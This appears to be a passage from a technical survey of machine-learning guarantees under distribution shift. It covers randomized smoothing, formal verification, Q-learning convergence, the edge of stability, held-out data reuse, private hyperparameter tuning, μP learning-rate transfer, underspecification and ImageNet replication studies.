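of the original. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The proof is based on the classifier most sensitive to a movement of length $r$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, this classifier answers "cat" on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. Its share of "cat" answers falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above 1/2 as long as $r < R$. No other classifier with the same initial share $p$ loses more than this.

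With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.32. In practice we have to estimate $p$ from samples. If the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies "cat", then $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.62. Each certificate therefore takes a thousand runs of the classifier and has a small chance of being wrong.

A radius of 0.32 is small for a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers that we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 0.006, or about 1.5 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, moves the image by the whole radius. Raising every number by 0.1, which many viewers would consider a small change in brightness, moves the image by 5.5. To certify a radius of 5.5 with $p = 0.9$, we would need noise with a standard deviation of 4.3, more than four times the full brightness range, and this noise would hide the picture.

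This guarantee relies on an assumption about how inputs can vary instead of their distribution. The certificate is valid for any input from any environment, but it covers only changes within a small distance of that input, and the changes in a new environment may be much larger. It also doesn't show that the answer is correct. A classifier can mislabel a photograph of an animal that never appeared in training and still have a large certified radius around that photograph.

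### Formal verification

Formal verification proves properties of a network by calculation rather than by sampling. Consider a tiny network with one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2.$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ is always positive. The quickest method computes a range for each unit in turn. Both hidden units lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between $-0.5$ and $1.5$. This range includes negative values because the calculation allows both units to equal 1 at once, which never happens. Splitting the problem into two cases proves that $y$ is positive. If $x \ge 0$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y \ge 0.5$. If $x \le 0$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y \ge 0.5$.

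Each unit that can be either zero or positive within the input set may double the number of cases to check, so fifty such units could produce $2^{50}$ cases, or about $10^{15}$. Verifiers avoid most of these cases by first computing rough ranges and splitting only where those ranges are too loose. Even so, the computation required limits them to modest networks or very small input sets.

Units with smooth, S-shaped responses cannot be split exactly into a few straight pieces, so a verifier encloses the curve between straight lines. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes a method meant to certify networks against realistic shifts. It starts with a rough enclosure and refines it where it is too loose to give an answer. The experiments use CIFAR-10 and MNIST (small handwritten digits), which are simpler than the tasks deployed systems perform.

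A verifier needs a mathematical description of the changes it should cover. This is easy to write for "every pixel may change by 0.01" but not for snow or a different hospital scanner. Engineers can train a second network to imitate such changes, as Robey does in work on improving performance in new environments. A proof that relies on such a network covers the images the network can produce. It cannot establish that those images resemble real snow, which has to be checked against data.

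### Fallback controllers

In physical systems, engineers can sometimes guarantee safety without proving anything about the learned component. They let the component control the system under normal conditions but add a monitor and a simple fallback controller. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after one more step of the worst possible behaviour. If not, the fallback takes over immediately.

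Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The monitor checks the situation every 0.1 seconds. The learned controller can accelerate by at most 3 m/s², and the brakes can slow the car by at least 8 m/s². In one more interval, the car could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 m/s. It would then need

$$\frac{20.3^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 25.8 \text{ metres}$$

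to stop. So the monitor applies the brakes if the obstacle is less than 27.8 metres away. As long as the gap is larger than this, the car will still be able to stop at the next check. At that check the monitor applies the same rule for the car's new speed and position, so by induction the car never hits the obstacle.

The proof holds for any learned controller, even one whose network outputs nonsense on unfamiliar inputs, but it depends on a model of the car and the road. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², the car can hit the obstacle at 12.4 m/s, or about 45 km/h. The engineer could assume wet roads, but then the fallback would have to start braking 43 metres from the obstacle. It would take over much more often on dry roads, where the learned controller may have been driving well.

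The monitor also needs the obstacle's position. If a neural network estimates that position from camera images, a shift in the images can make the guarantee fail, because the monitor cannot brake for an obstacle that the network has not detected. Radar or another independent sensor can reduce this risk, but the guarantee then depends on how that sensor behaves in the new environment.

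## Experiments on hand tuning

The guarantees so far apply to algorithms as theorists define them, but engineers usually tune those algorithms by hand before deployment. They try different hyperparameters (settings that training doesn't learn from the data, such as the learning rate), code details and surrounding software, and keep what scores well. Tuning can turn the algorithm into one that the guarantees don't cover. It also reuses the held-out data, and it can produce settings that suit only the environment where the engineers chose them.

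### Q-learning in theory and in practice

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(x,a)$ of the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $x$ and acts optimally afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma < 1$. When an action earns reward $r$ and leads to state $x'$, the algorithm updates

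$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a') - Q(x,a)\right].$$

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and a table holds a separate estimate for each pair.
- Rewards are bounded, and the agent tries every pair infinitely often.
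- For each pair, the step sizes $\alpha$ add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … qualifies, but a constant step size doesn't.

The proof works because the update pulls the table towards a target whose largest error is at most $\gamma$ times the table's current largest error. Shrinking step sizes average out the noise.

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, because most interesting problems have too many states to list. Each update then also changes the estimates for other states, so the convergence proof no longer applies. Suppose there are two states, one action and no rewards, so both correct values are 0. A single parameter $w$ determines both estimates, which are $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second. If the algorithm keeps updating on the move from the first state to the second, each update changes $w$ to $w +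 \alpha(2\gamma w - w)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, $w$ grows by 8% each time, and after 100 updates it is about 2,200 times its starting value instead of approaching 0. With a table, the same updates would make the first estimate settle at 0.9 times the second.

*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) describes what practitioners add to make training work on Atari games. They store past experience and train on random batches of it, compute the target from an older copy of the network, and clip every reward to lie between −1 and 1. The theorem includes none of these techniques, and clipping also changes the goal, because an action worth 100 points counts the same as an action worth 1. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a tuned deep Q-learning agent to succeed in a new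 game.

### The edge of stability

A similar mismatch affects gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a network's weights a small step in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. If the loss is $\frac{1}{2}ax^2$ and the step size is $\eta$, each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta a$, so $x$ converges to the minimum only if $a$ is below $2/\eta$. For example, when $a = 20$, a step size of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8 and $x$ shrinks towards the minimum, while a step size of 0.11 gives a factor of −1.2 and $x$ overshoots the minimum by more each time.

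For a network, the counterpart of $a$ is the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. If the sharpness stays below $L$ along a step, the loss falls by at least $\eta(1 - \eta L/2)$ times the squared length of the gradient. Classical convergence proofs add up these decreases, so they require $L < 2/\eta$.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that training usually violates this condition. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all the training data. The sharpness rose until it reached $2/\eta$ and then hovered at or just above that value. In one run with $\eta = 0.01$, the weights began to oscillate when the sharpness passed $2/\eta = 200$, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But the run didn't diverge, and the loss kept falling over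 the long term, with many short rises.

Engineers could choose a step size small enough to satisfy the theorem, but training would be very slow. For one standard image classifier, Cohen and colleagues calculated that it would take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, which is far too large for the theorem, it took 329. Anyone who tunes the step size for speed will therefore choose one that the proof doesn't cover.

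In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee propose an explanation for why training doesn't diverge. As the oscillations grow, the third-order term of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out, pushes the weights towards a region with lower sharpness, where the oscillations shrink. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) models the average path through the oscillations and accurately predicts long stretches of training, but the calculation is feasible only for small networks and datasets.

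Practitioners rarely use full-batch gradient descent, and Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness doesn't settle at $2/\eta$ when each step uses a small random batch. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient does settle at $2/\eta$.

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with 150 million parameters. They built a quadratic approximation of the loss at several points in training and ran the optimizer on it with learning rates and batch sizes up to four times larger or smaller. At large batch sizes, a slightly higher learning rate would have made the run diverge, while at small and medium sizes the limit came from noise in the batches. They conclude that most language-model training takes place at one of these two limits. They had to leave out the most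 extreme 1% of training sequences, because nearly every setting diverged when those were included.

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) varies the learning rate and finds that training comes closer to the edge of stability as batches grow. Meterez and colleagues argue that changing only the learning rate cannot distinguish instability caused by large steps from instability caused by noise.

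Meterez and colleagues also used the quadratic approximation to predict the loss. Late in training, its predictions held for up to 10% of the run, but early in training they failed almost at once. This is useful evidence about how training behaves, but it doesn't guarantee convergence, because nobody has proved that other networks will behave the same way.

### Choosing by held-out score

The held-out bound avoids these problems, but it holds only if engineers finalize the predictor before looking at the held-out data, and tuning breaks that condition.

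The damage is small if they list the candidates in advance. For 1,000 configurations and 10,000 held-out examples, we add up the failure probabilities as before, and the margin becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 1{,}000 + \ln 40}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.023.$$

The margin is 2.3 percentage points instead of 1.4, and it holds for whichever configuration the engineers pick. Even with a million configurations, it is only 3.0 points.

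Usually, though, engineers look at one score before deciding what to try next. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on new data. An engineer generates 1,000 classifiers that guess at random and scores each one on a held-out set. The engineer then reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. Each classifier now agrees with about 50.4% of the held-out labels. These small advantages add up, so the vote scores about 60% on the held-out set, but its accuracy on new data is still 50%.

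The 2.3-point margin doesn't apply because the vote wasn't on the original list. It depends on 1,000 yes-or-no results, so it could have been any of $2^{1{,}000}$ classifiers. With that number, the formula gives a margin of 18.7 points. In general, $k$ adaptive queries to $n$ held-out examples can cause an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ in the worst case. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proved that carefully randomized answers can support far more queries. The randomness limits how much any one held-out example can influence what the engineers try next.

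Ordinary tuning isn't designed to exploit the held-out set like this. Researchers have studied how much such tuning overfits in practice by replicating the ImageNet test set.

Noisy scores can also lead engineers to pick the wrong algorithm. In reinforcement learning, two runs with identical settings can produce very different results. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues ran four algorithms in six small environments, with 250 runs for every setting. They then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs. On Acrobot, a simple control task, 47% of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms incorrectly with three runs per setting, and 22% still did with 30 runs.

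### The privacy cost of tuning

Differential privacy is a guarantee that distribution shift cannot break, but careless tuning can. It limits what a published model can reveal about any one person in the training data. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. A randomized training algorithm $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

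$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of 1.105. All the randomness comes from noise the algorithm adds, so this bound holds even if the data aren't i.i.d. or don't resemble the data in deployment.

However, the guarantee covers only the computations included in the privacy accounting. Suppose a hospital trains privately with 100 different learning rates at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each, compares the results on patient records and publishes the best model. Because the choice depends on all 100 runs, simple accounting adds their values to give $\varepsilon = 10$, which allows one patient's record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000. If the hospital chose the learning rate with ordinary, non-private training runs, the whole procedure may have no valid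 $\varepsilon$. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) shows that settings chosen with non-private runs can leak private information. For instance, one unusual patient might change which learning rate works best.

Extending earlier work by Liu and Talwar, they analyze a cheaper approach, which is to make the number of runs random. In the simplest version, the engineer picks a configuration at random for each run, stops after each run with probability $s$, and publishes only the best result. Let $q(x)$ be the probability density of getting model $x$ from one run and $b(x)$ the probability of getting a better one. If ties are negligible, the density of publishing $x$ is

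$$\frac{s\,q(x)}{\left[s + (1-s)\,b(x)\right]^2}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ covers both the training and the scoring, changing one record changes $q(x)$ and the bracketed term by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ each. The bracketed term is squared, so the total privacy loss is at most $3\varepsilon$. For the hospital, this is 0.3, even if $s = 1\%$ and the search takes 100 runs on average.

### Measures that depend on the tuning

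Engineers might be able to choose settings without a held-out set if they could predict a network's error on new data from the trained network and its training data. Researchers have proposed many measures for this, some of which come from the generalization bounds in the first section. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, found that small changes in training can reverse a measure's trend even when the network's actual error hardly changes.

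One of the measures they tested is the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every path from a network's input to its output. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on small pictures of clothing and increased the number of training examples. With one common optimizer, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily. With Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and went both up and down. When they lowered Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the path norm jumped to between 100,000 and a million, then fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the training set grew. In another experiment, they corrupted more and more of the labels, and a tenfold change in the learning rate reversed the path norm's trend.

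Part of the problem is that weights can change without affecting the predictions. If a layer rescales its outputs to a standard size, multiplying its incoming weights by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged but changes a measure based on the size of those weights. Zhang and Louis prove that, for networks with this property, two training schedules can produce the same predictor at every step while such measures differ by orders of magnitude.

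A PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the optimizer, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the networks' errors on these were clearly different. Another PAC-Bayes bound, based on how likely random weights are to fit the training labels, ranked the datasets correctly. But it hardly depends on how the network was trained, so it can't help much with choosing a learning rate. These results don't make the bounds false, because a valid bound can be so far above the true error that we can't infer changes in the error from changes in the bound.

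### Do good settings transfer to new environments?

A new setting can greatly affect how well an agent performs. Obando-Ceron and colleagues recount that researchers developed Rainbow, a game-playing agent, for Atari games with 200 million frames of play. A newer method, SiMPLe, then beat it in a version of the test that allowed only 100,000 actions. Another team retuned Rainbow for the shorter test, without changing the underlying algorithm, and beat SiMPLe.

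Obando-Ceron and colleagues then studied such effects systematically. They varied 12 hyperparameters for two agents on 26 Atari games, in about 108,000 training runs. To measure whether a hyperparameter's setting transfers, they ranked its values in each situation and scored how far the ranks moved. A score of 0 means the order never changes. If three batch sizes rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 3, 2, 1 in another, the first and last move by the maximum of two places and the middle one doesn't move, so the score is 2/3.

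Good settings mostly carried over from one agent to the other, which is not surprising because both are versions of Q-learning. They mostly didn't carry over when training went from 100,000 actions to 40 million frames. One of the settings that most needed retuning was a small constant in Adam, included mainly to avoid numerical errors. Settings carried over worst between games, and for some pairs the ranking of batch sizes was completely reversed.

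A deep Q-learning agent looked reliable when Patterson and colleagues tuned it separately for each of their six environments. When they used the same settings in all six, it did worse than random actions in two of them.

But a change in ranks doesn't show how much performance we lose by keeping the old settings. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured this loss directly in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, for agents that learn from fixed datasets of past behaviour. They trained 162,864 policies (rules for choosing actions) with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, covering robotics, navigation and Atari. They scaled the scores so that random behaviour gets 0 and the policy that produced the dataset gets 1.

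Tuning changed which algorithm looked best. On 49 datasets, the algorithm IQL scored below another, BCQ, with the published settings but above it after tuning. The untuned runs used the algorithms' original code and the tuned runs used the team's own pipeline, so the difference in code may explain part of the change. Within that pipeline, however, performance varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. Most of the gains from tuning came within 25 to 50 trials, but the algorithms' ranking on continuous-control tasks took longer to settle.

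The choice of datasets also affected the ranking. In random selections of 10 to 15 continuous-control datasets, about the size of many published benchmarks, the winner differed from the overall winner 20–25% of the time.

Despite all this, Omi and colleagues found a simple way to get decent settings for a new environment:

1. For each environment already studied, keep the best 10% of the training runs.
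2. Pool these runs across environments.
3. Set each numerical hyperparameter to its median in the pool, and each categorical one to its most common value.

They tested this with six algorithms on 25 environments that they had left out of the pool. The usual software defaults scored 0.47, the medians 0.70 and full tuning 0.93, each averaged over the middle half of the scores. The medians achieved half of the gain from full tuning without any trials in the new environment, probably because good values often lie in broad ranges that overlap between environments. This result is compatible with the reversals in the Atari study, since the best value can change between environments while the median remains good enough in both.

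The medians are not guaranteed to work in an environment unlike those in the pool. The 57 continuous-control datasets come from only 30 families of environments, so some test environments may have been closely related to ones in the pool. Where trials in the new environment are easy to run, they are worth running for the other half of the gain.

### Learning rates for larger networks

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, complains that theorems about idealized limits rarely make testable predictions about real models. Maximal Update Parametrization (μP), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, is an exception. Its rules let researchers tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one, where a search would take too much compute.

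The main rule is that the learning rate of the hidden layers should be proportional to $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the network. Each unit adds up $d$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The initial weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows like $\sqrt{d}$. But training moves the weights in directions that line up with the inputs, so the contributions of the changes add up and grow like $d$. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient, so one step changes the unit's output by roughly $d\eta$ times the typical input. The rule keeps this change constant as the width grows. If 0.01 works best at width 256, the rule gives 0.01/16 ≈ 0.0006 at width 4,096.

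*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives the first proof that this works. It shows that under μP the best learning rate, before the factor of $1/d$ is applied, approaches a nonzero constant as the width grows, while under the standard rules it shifts. The proof is for linear networks, which can only compute linear functions of their inputs, so this theorem too covers a simpler system than the ones people deploy. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) lists several extensions of the rules to other architectures and optimizers.

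Experiments by Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, also cast doubt on the usual explanation. They found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, keeps the changes inside the network similar across widths, rather than μP. They could largely replace μP's scaling with a different warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites evidence that μP's benefits come mainly early in training and last longer only if engineers also adjust the weight decay.

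The theory led to a useful rule, although the rule may work for a different reason than the derivation gives. An engineer can check it with little compute by tuning networks of three or four widths and seeing whether the best learning rate stays the same. The rule applies to changes in network size and doesn't guarantee that the same learning rate will suit new data.

### One model with two harnesses

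Engineers also tune the harness, which is the software around a trained model. For an AI agent, the harness passes observations to the model, controls how much of the history the model receives, and carries out the actions the model selects.

Suppose an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles that each take several hundred actions. One harness shows the model only its last 50 actions, so the model often no longer has access to a rule it found earlier, and it fails 40% of the puzzles. With a second harness that lets it keep notes, the same model fails only 10%.

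If engineers measured the 40% on 1,000 held-out puzzles, Hoeffding's margin would be 4.3 points. The error with the second harness would lie far outside that margin, even though the puzzles and the model's weights are the same. The bound covers only the combination of model and harness that the engineers tested, so they have to repeat the measurement whenever they change the harness.

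## Experiments that move trained models to new data

In the first section's two-group example, one training procedure could return either of two predictors with the same held-out error but different errors elsewhere. Researchers can check whether real training does this by training several models, freezing them and scoring them on data from another source. Because they change one thing at a time, they can tell what caused a drop in accuracy. But they choose the new data, often because it is difficult, so these experiments can't show how often such data turns up in use.

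### Fifty runs of one training procedure

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the other random choices in training. They then tested the 50 models on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet's held-out images corrupted with effects such as pixelation, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of objects in unusual settings and positions. They did the same with 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network first trained on a much bigger image collection.

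The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across models in brackets, in percentage points. The corruptions are at their highest intensity.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
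| Contrast changed | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |

On pixelated images, the scores of the 50 ResNet-50 models vary more than 20 times as much as on ordinary images. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the best and worst models are about 11 points apart. Held-out scores would not have helped to pick the best model, because their correlation with the scores on corrupted images is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

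Still, all 50 models share most of the loss. The average model loses 56 points on pixelated images, and the seed explains only the variation around that average. But changing the seed produces only a few of the predictors that training could return, so the experiment probably understates how much they can differ.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can also disagree on individual images. Pairs of ResNet-50 models gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images, although their accuracy on ObjectNet varied by only 0.2 points. Part of this increase comes from the choice of classes, since ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet and the pairs disagreed on 25% of the ImageNet images from those classes. Each model was also wrong on three in four ObjectNet images, which gave the pairs many chances to disagree by making different errors.

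BiT's accuracy on pixelated images is nearly three times that of ResNet-50, and pairs of BiT runs disagree on 25% of ObjectNet images, compared with 51% for ResNet-50. But on images with changed contrast, the variation between BiT runs is more than twice that between ResNet-50 runs.

### The same ambiguity in medicine

A model of an epidemic shows how this can happen even with two parameters. Let $\beta$ be the number of people an infected person infects per day when everyone else is susceptible, and let $D$ be the average number of days that an infection lasts. In the early weeks almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$ per day. Case counts from those weeks determine only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. The share of the population infected at the peak is

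$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D},$$

which is 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted this kind of model to simulated data that followed it exactly. The value of $D$ at which they started the fitting procedure largely determined the forecast.

They found a similar ambiguity in real genetic data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. People often inherit neighbouring variants together, so researchers group these into clusters and use one variant from each. Their choice hardly affects the predictions within the population that supplied the data. In another population, the same variants may occur together less often, and a score that uses a stand-in for the variant that affects the trait will then be less accurate.

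Researchers built 1,000 genetic scores for the pressure inside the eye, using different variants from each cluster. All the scores did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance varied far more in a group labeled "non-British". The rank correlation between the scores' performance in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A standard rule for picking the variants did slightly better than random picks on the British data and no better on the other group. These scores are linear models, so the problem isn't specific to deep networks.

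The third medical test used a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it ten times with different random seeds on images from four types of camera, then tested it on a fifth. The ten models' performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the difference was too large to attribute to the small sample of 287 images from the new camera (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave almost equally reliable probabilities for images from the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed clearly on images from the fifth.

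A similar test on skin conditions is less convincing. Only one of the four skin types analyzed showed more variation than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03), and one such result in four tests is not very surprising. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory.

### When the data reward a false cue

Underspecification means that training could have returned a better predictor with the same held-out score. In other cases, the training data favour a bad predictor over a good one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink carries information from the doctor's examination, so a predictor that ignores it scores worse on held-out images. Patients whom no doctor has examined yet have no ink marks, so the network can't rely on this information when diagnosing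 them.

If a procedure is underspecified, engineers can add a requirement, such as good performance on a new camera, without giving up held-out accuracy, but to stop a network from using the ink, they have to accept lower held-out accuracy or change the data.

Retraining with several seeds helps distinguish underspecification from a false cue in the training data. If the models vary a lot in the new environment, the procedure is underspecified there. If they all fail in the same way, they may have learned a false cue that improves accuracy on the training data, or the learning algorithm may select the same predictor every time from several that are equally good in the training environment.

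A model can learn to rely on a false cue even when it doesn't need it. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) trace this to two kinds of imbalance in the data, one geometric and one statistical. To illustrate the statistical kind, suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$. A faint feature always equals half the label, while a cue equals the label in 90% of the training examples and its opposite in the other 10%. A linear classifier could use the feature alone and make no mistakes.

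Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero. With logistic loss, it first changes each weight in proportion to the average product of that input and the label, which is 0.5 for the feature and 0.8 for the cue, so the cue initially gets more weight. The feature's weight later becomes larger, but the cue's weight never returns to zero. When the feature's weight has reached 6, the cue's is still about 1.2. The feature then contributes 3 to the classifier's score and the cue 1.2, so the classifier labels every training example correctly. If the feature is less than 40% as strong in deployment as in training and the cue points the wrong way, the classifier mislabels the example.

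Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, finds the examples that contradict such a cue by slightly changing the inputs to a fully trained network. The network classifies most training examples with a shared rule based on the cue but has to fit the exceptions one by one, so these small changes flip its answers on the exceptions far more often. On Waterbirds, where a photograph's background usually matches the kind of bird, ordinary training gave 57.3% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Giving the detected examples more influence in a second round of training raised this to 80.8%, while a method given the true groups reached 85.8%. This partly solves the problem that group DRO needs a list of groups.

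### A rebuilt test set

For almost a decade, engineers tuned image classifiers on the same held-out ImageNet images, which in theory could have made the scores meaningless. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired crowd workers to check the labels using instructions closely modelled on the originals. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

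The drop could have three sources:

$$\text{old score} - \text{new score} = \text{reuse} + \text{distribution shift} + \text{sampling error}.$$

With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error explains at most about one point. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models came after more tuning on the old images, so if reuse were to blame, their advantage should shrink on new ones. Instead it grew. On ImageNet the new accuracy was close to

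$$1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%,$$

so a lead of 5 points on the old images became a lead of about 5.5 on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. The models' ranking hardly changed either.

This is good evidence that reusing the test set did little harm, although Recht and colleagues admit that reuse could have lowered every model's score by the same number of points. They suggest that standard training produces a limited variety of models, so there may have been few opportunities to overfit. This would mean that the effective number of candidates in the previous section's formula was small.

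They also showed directly that the choice of images affects accuracy. For each candidate photograph, they recorded the share of crowd workers who agreed that it showed the class in question. They then built three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool, each with a different average agreement. At 73% average agreement, close to the original set's 71%, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. At 85% it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93% it was 2.1 points higher.

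In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained the large accuracy drop on the set that nearly matched the original's agreement by a bias in the matching. About ten workers judged each image, which measures agreement only roughly. Suppose half the candidate images have a true agreement rate of 50% and half a rate of 90%, while 90% of the original images have the higher rate. Among images that exactly seven of ten workers accept, the average true rate is then 63% in the candidate pool and 83% in the original set. Matching the measured rates therefore selects candidate images that are harder than the originals.

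After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop. Their result supports the view that the test distribution had shifted, because the new test set matched the original less closely than it appeared to. It also shows how sensitive accuracy is to a detail of data collection that papers would not normally report.

### Accuracy on a line

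The straight-line relationship that Recht and colleagues found is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks, and tested them before and after a range of shifts. They plotted accuracies on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, a line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet set, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world.

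Changing the hyperparameters, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line but rarely away from it. So in these environments, the usual practice of improving the held-out score also improves accuracy after the shift. The domain adaptation bounds don't predict this relationship. They guarantee similar accuracy only when the two distributions are close, whereas here the accuracies differ a lot but one still predicts the other.

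Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that would produce such a line. Suppose each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$, and each image has a difficulty drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the classifier gets an image of difficulty $\tau$ right with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$, its average accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right).$$

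On the probit scale this is a linear function of $s_j$ for every test set, so the accuracies on any two test sets lie on a line. For example, if $\sigma = 1$ and two classifiers have skills 1.5 and 0.5, raising the average difficulty from 0 to 0.5 lowers the first classifier's accuracy from 86% to 76% and the second's from 64% to 50%. The order stays the same and the better classifier loses less, as on the rebuilt ImageNet. The model assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers, but a false cue can make different images hard for different classifiers.

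Miller and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which the shift moves the data in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction any given linear classifier relies on, so the shift affects all such classifiers similarly. They also predict that the line should no longer fit well if the shift changes how the inputs vary together. To test this, they added two kinds of random noise to CIFAR-10 images. The line explained 93% of the variation when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, but only 44% when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel.

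These lines are compatible with the results from the 50 ResNet-50 models. The models in a plot like this cover a wide range of accuracies, so a line can fit very well and still leave differences that matter. If accuracies after the shift have a standard deviation of 10 points across models and 1 point around the line, the line accounts for 99% of the variance, but two models with the same held-out score could still end up 3 points apart.

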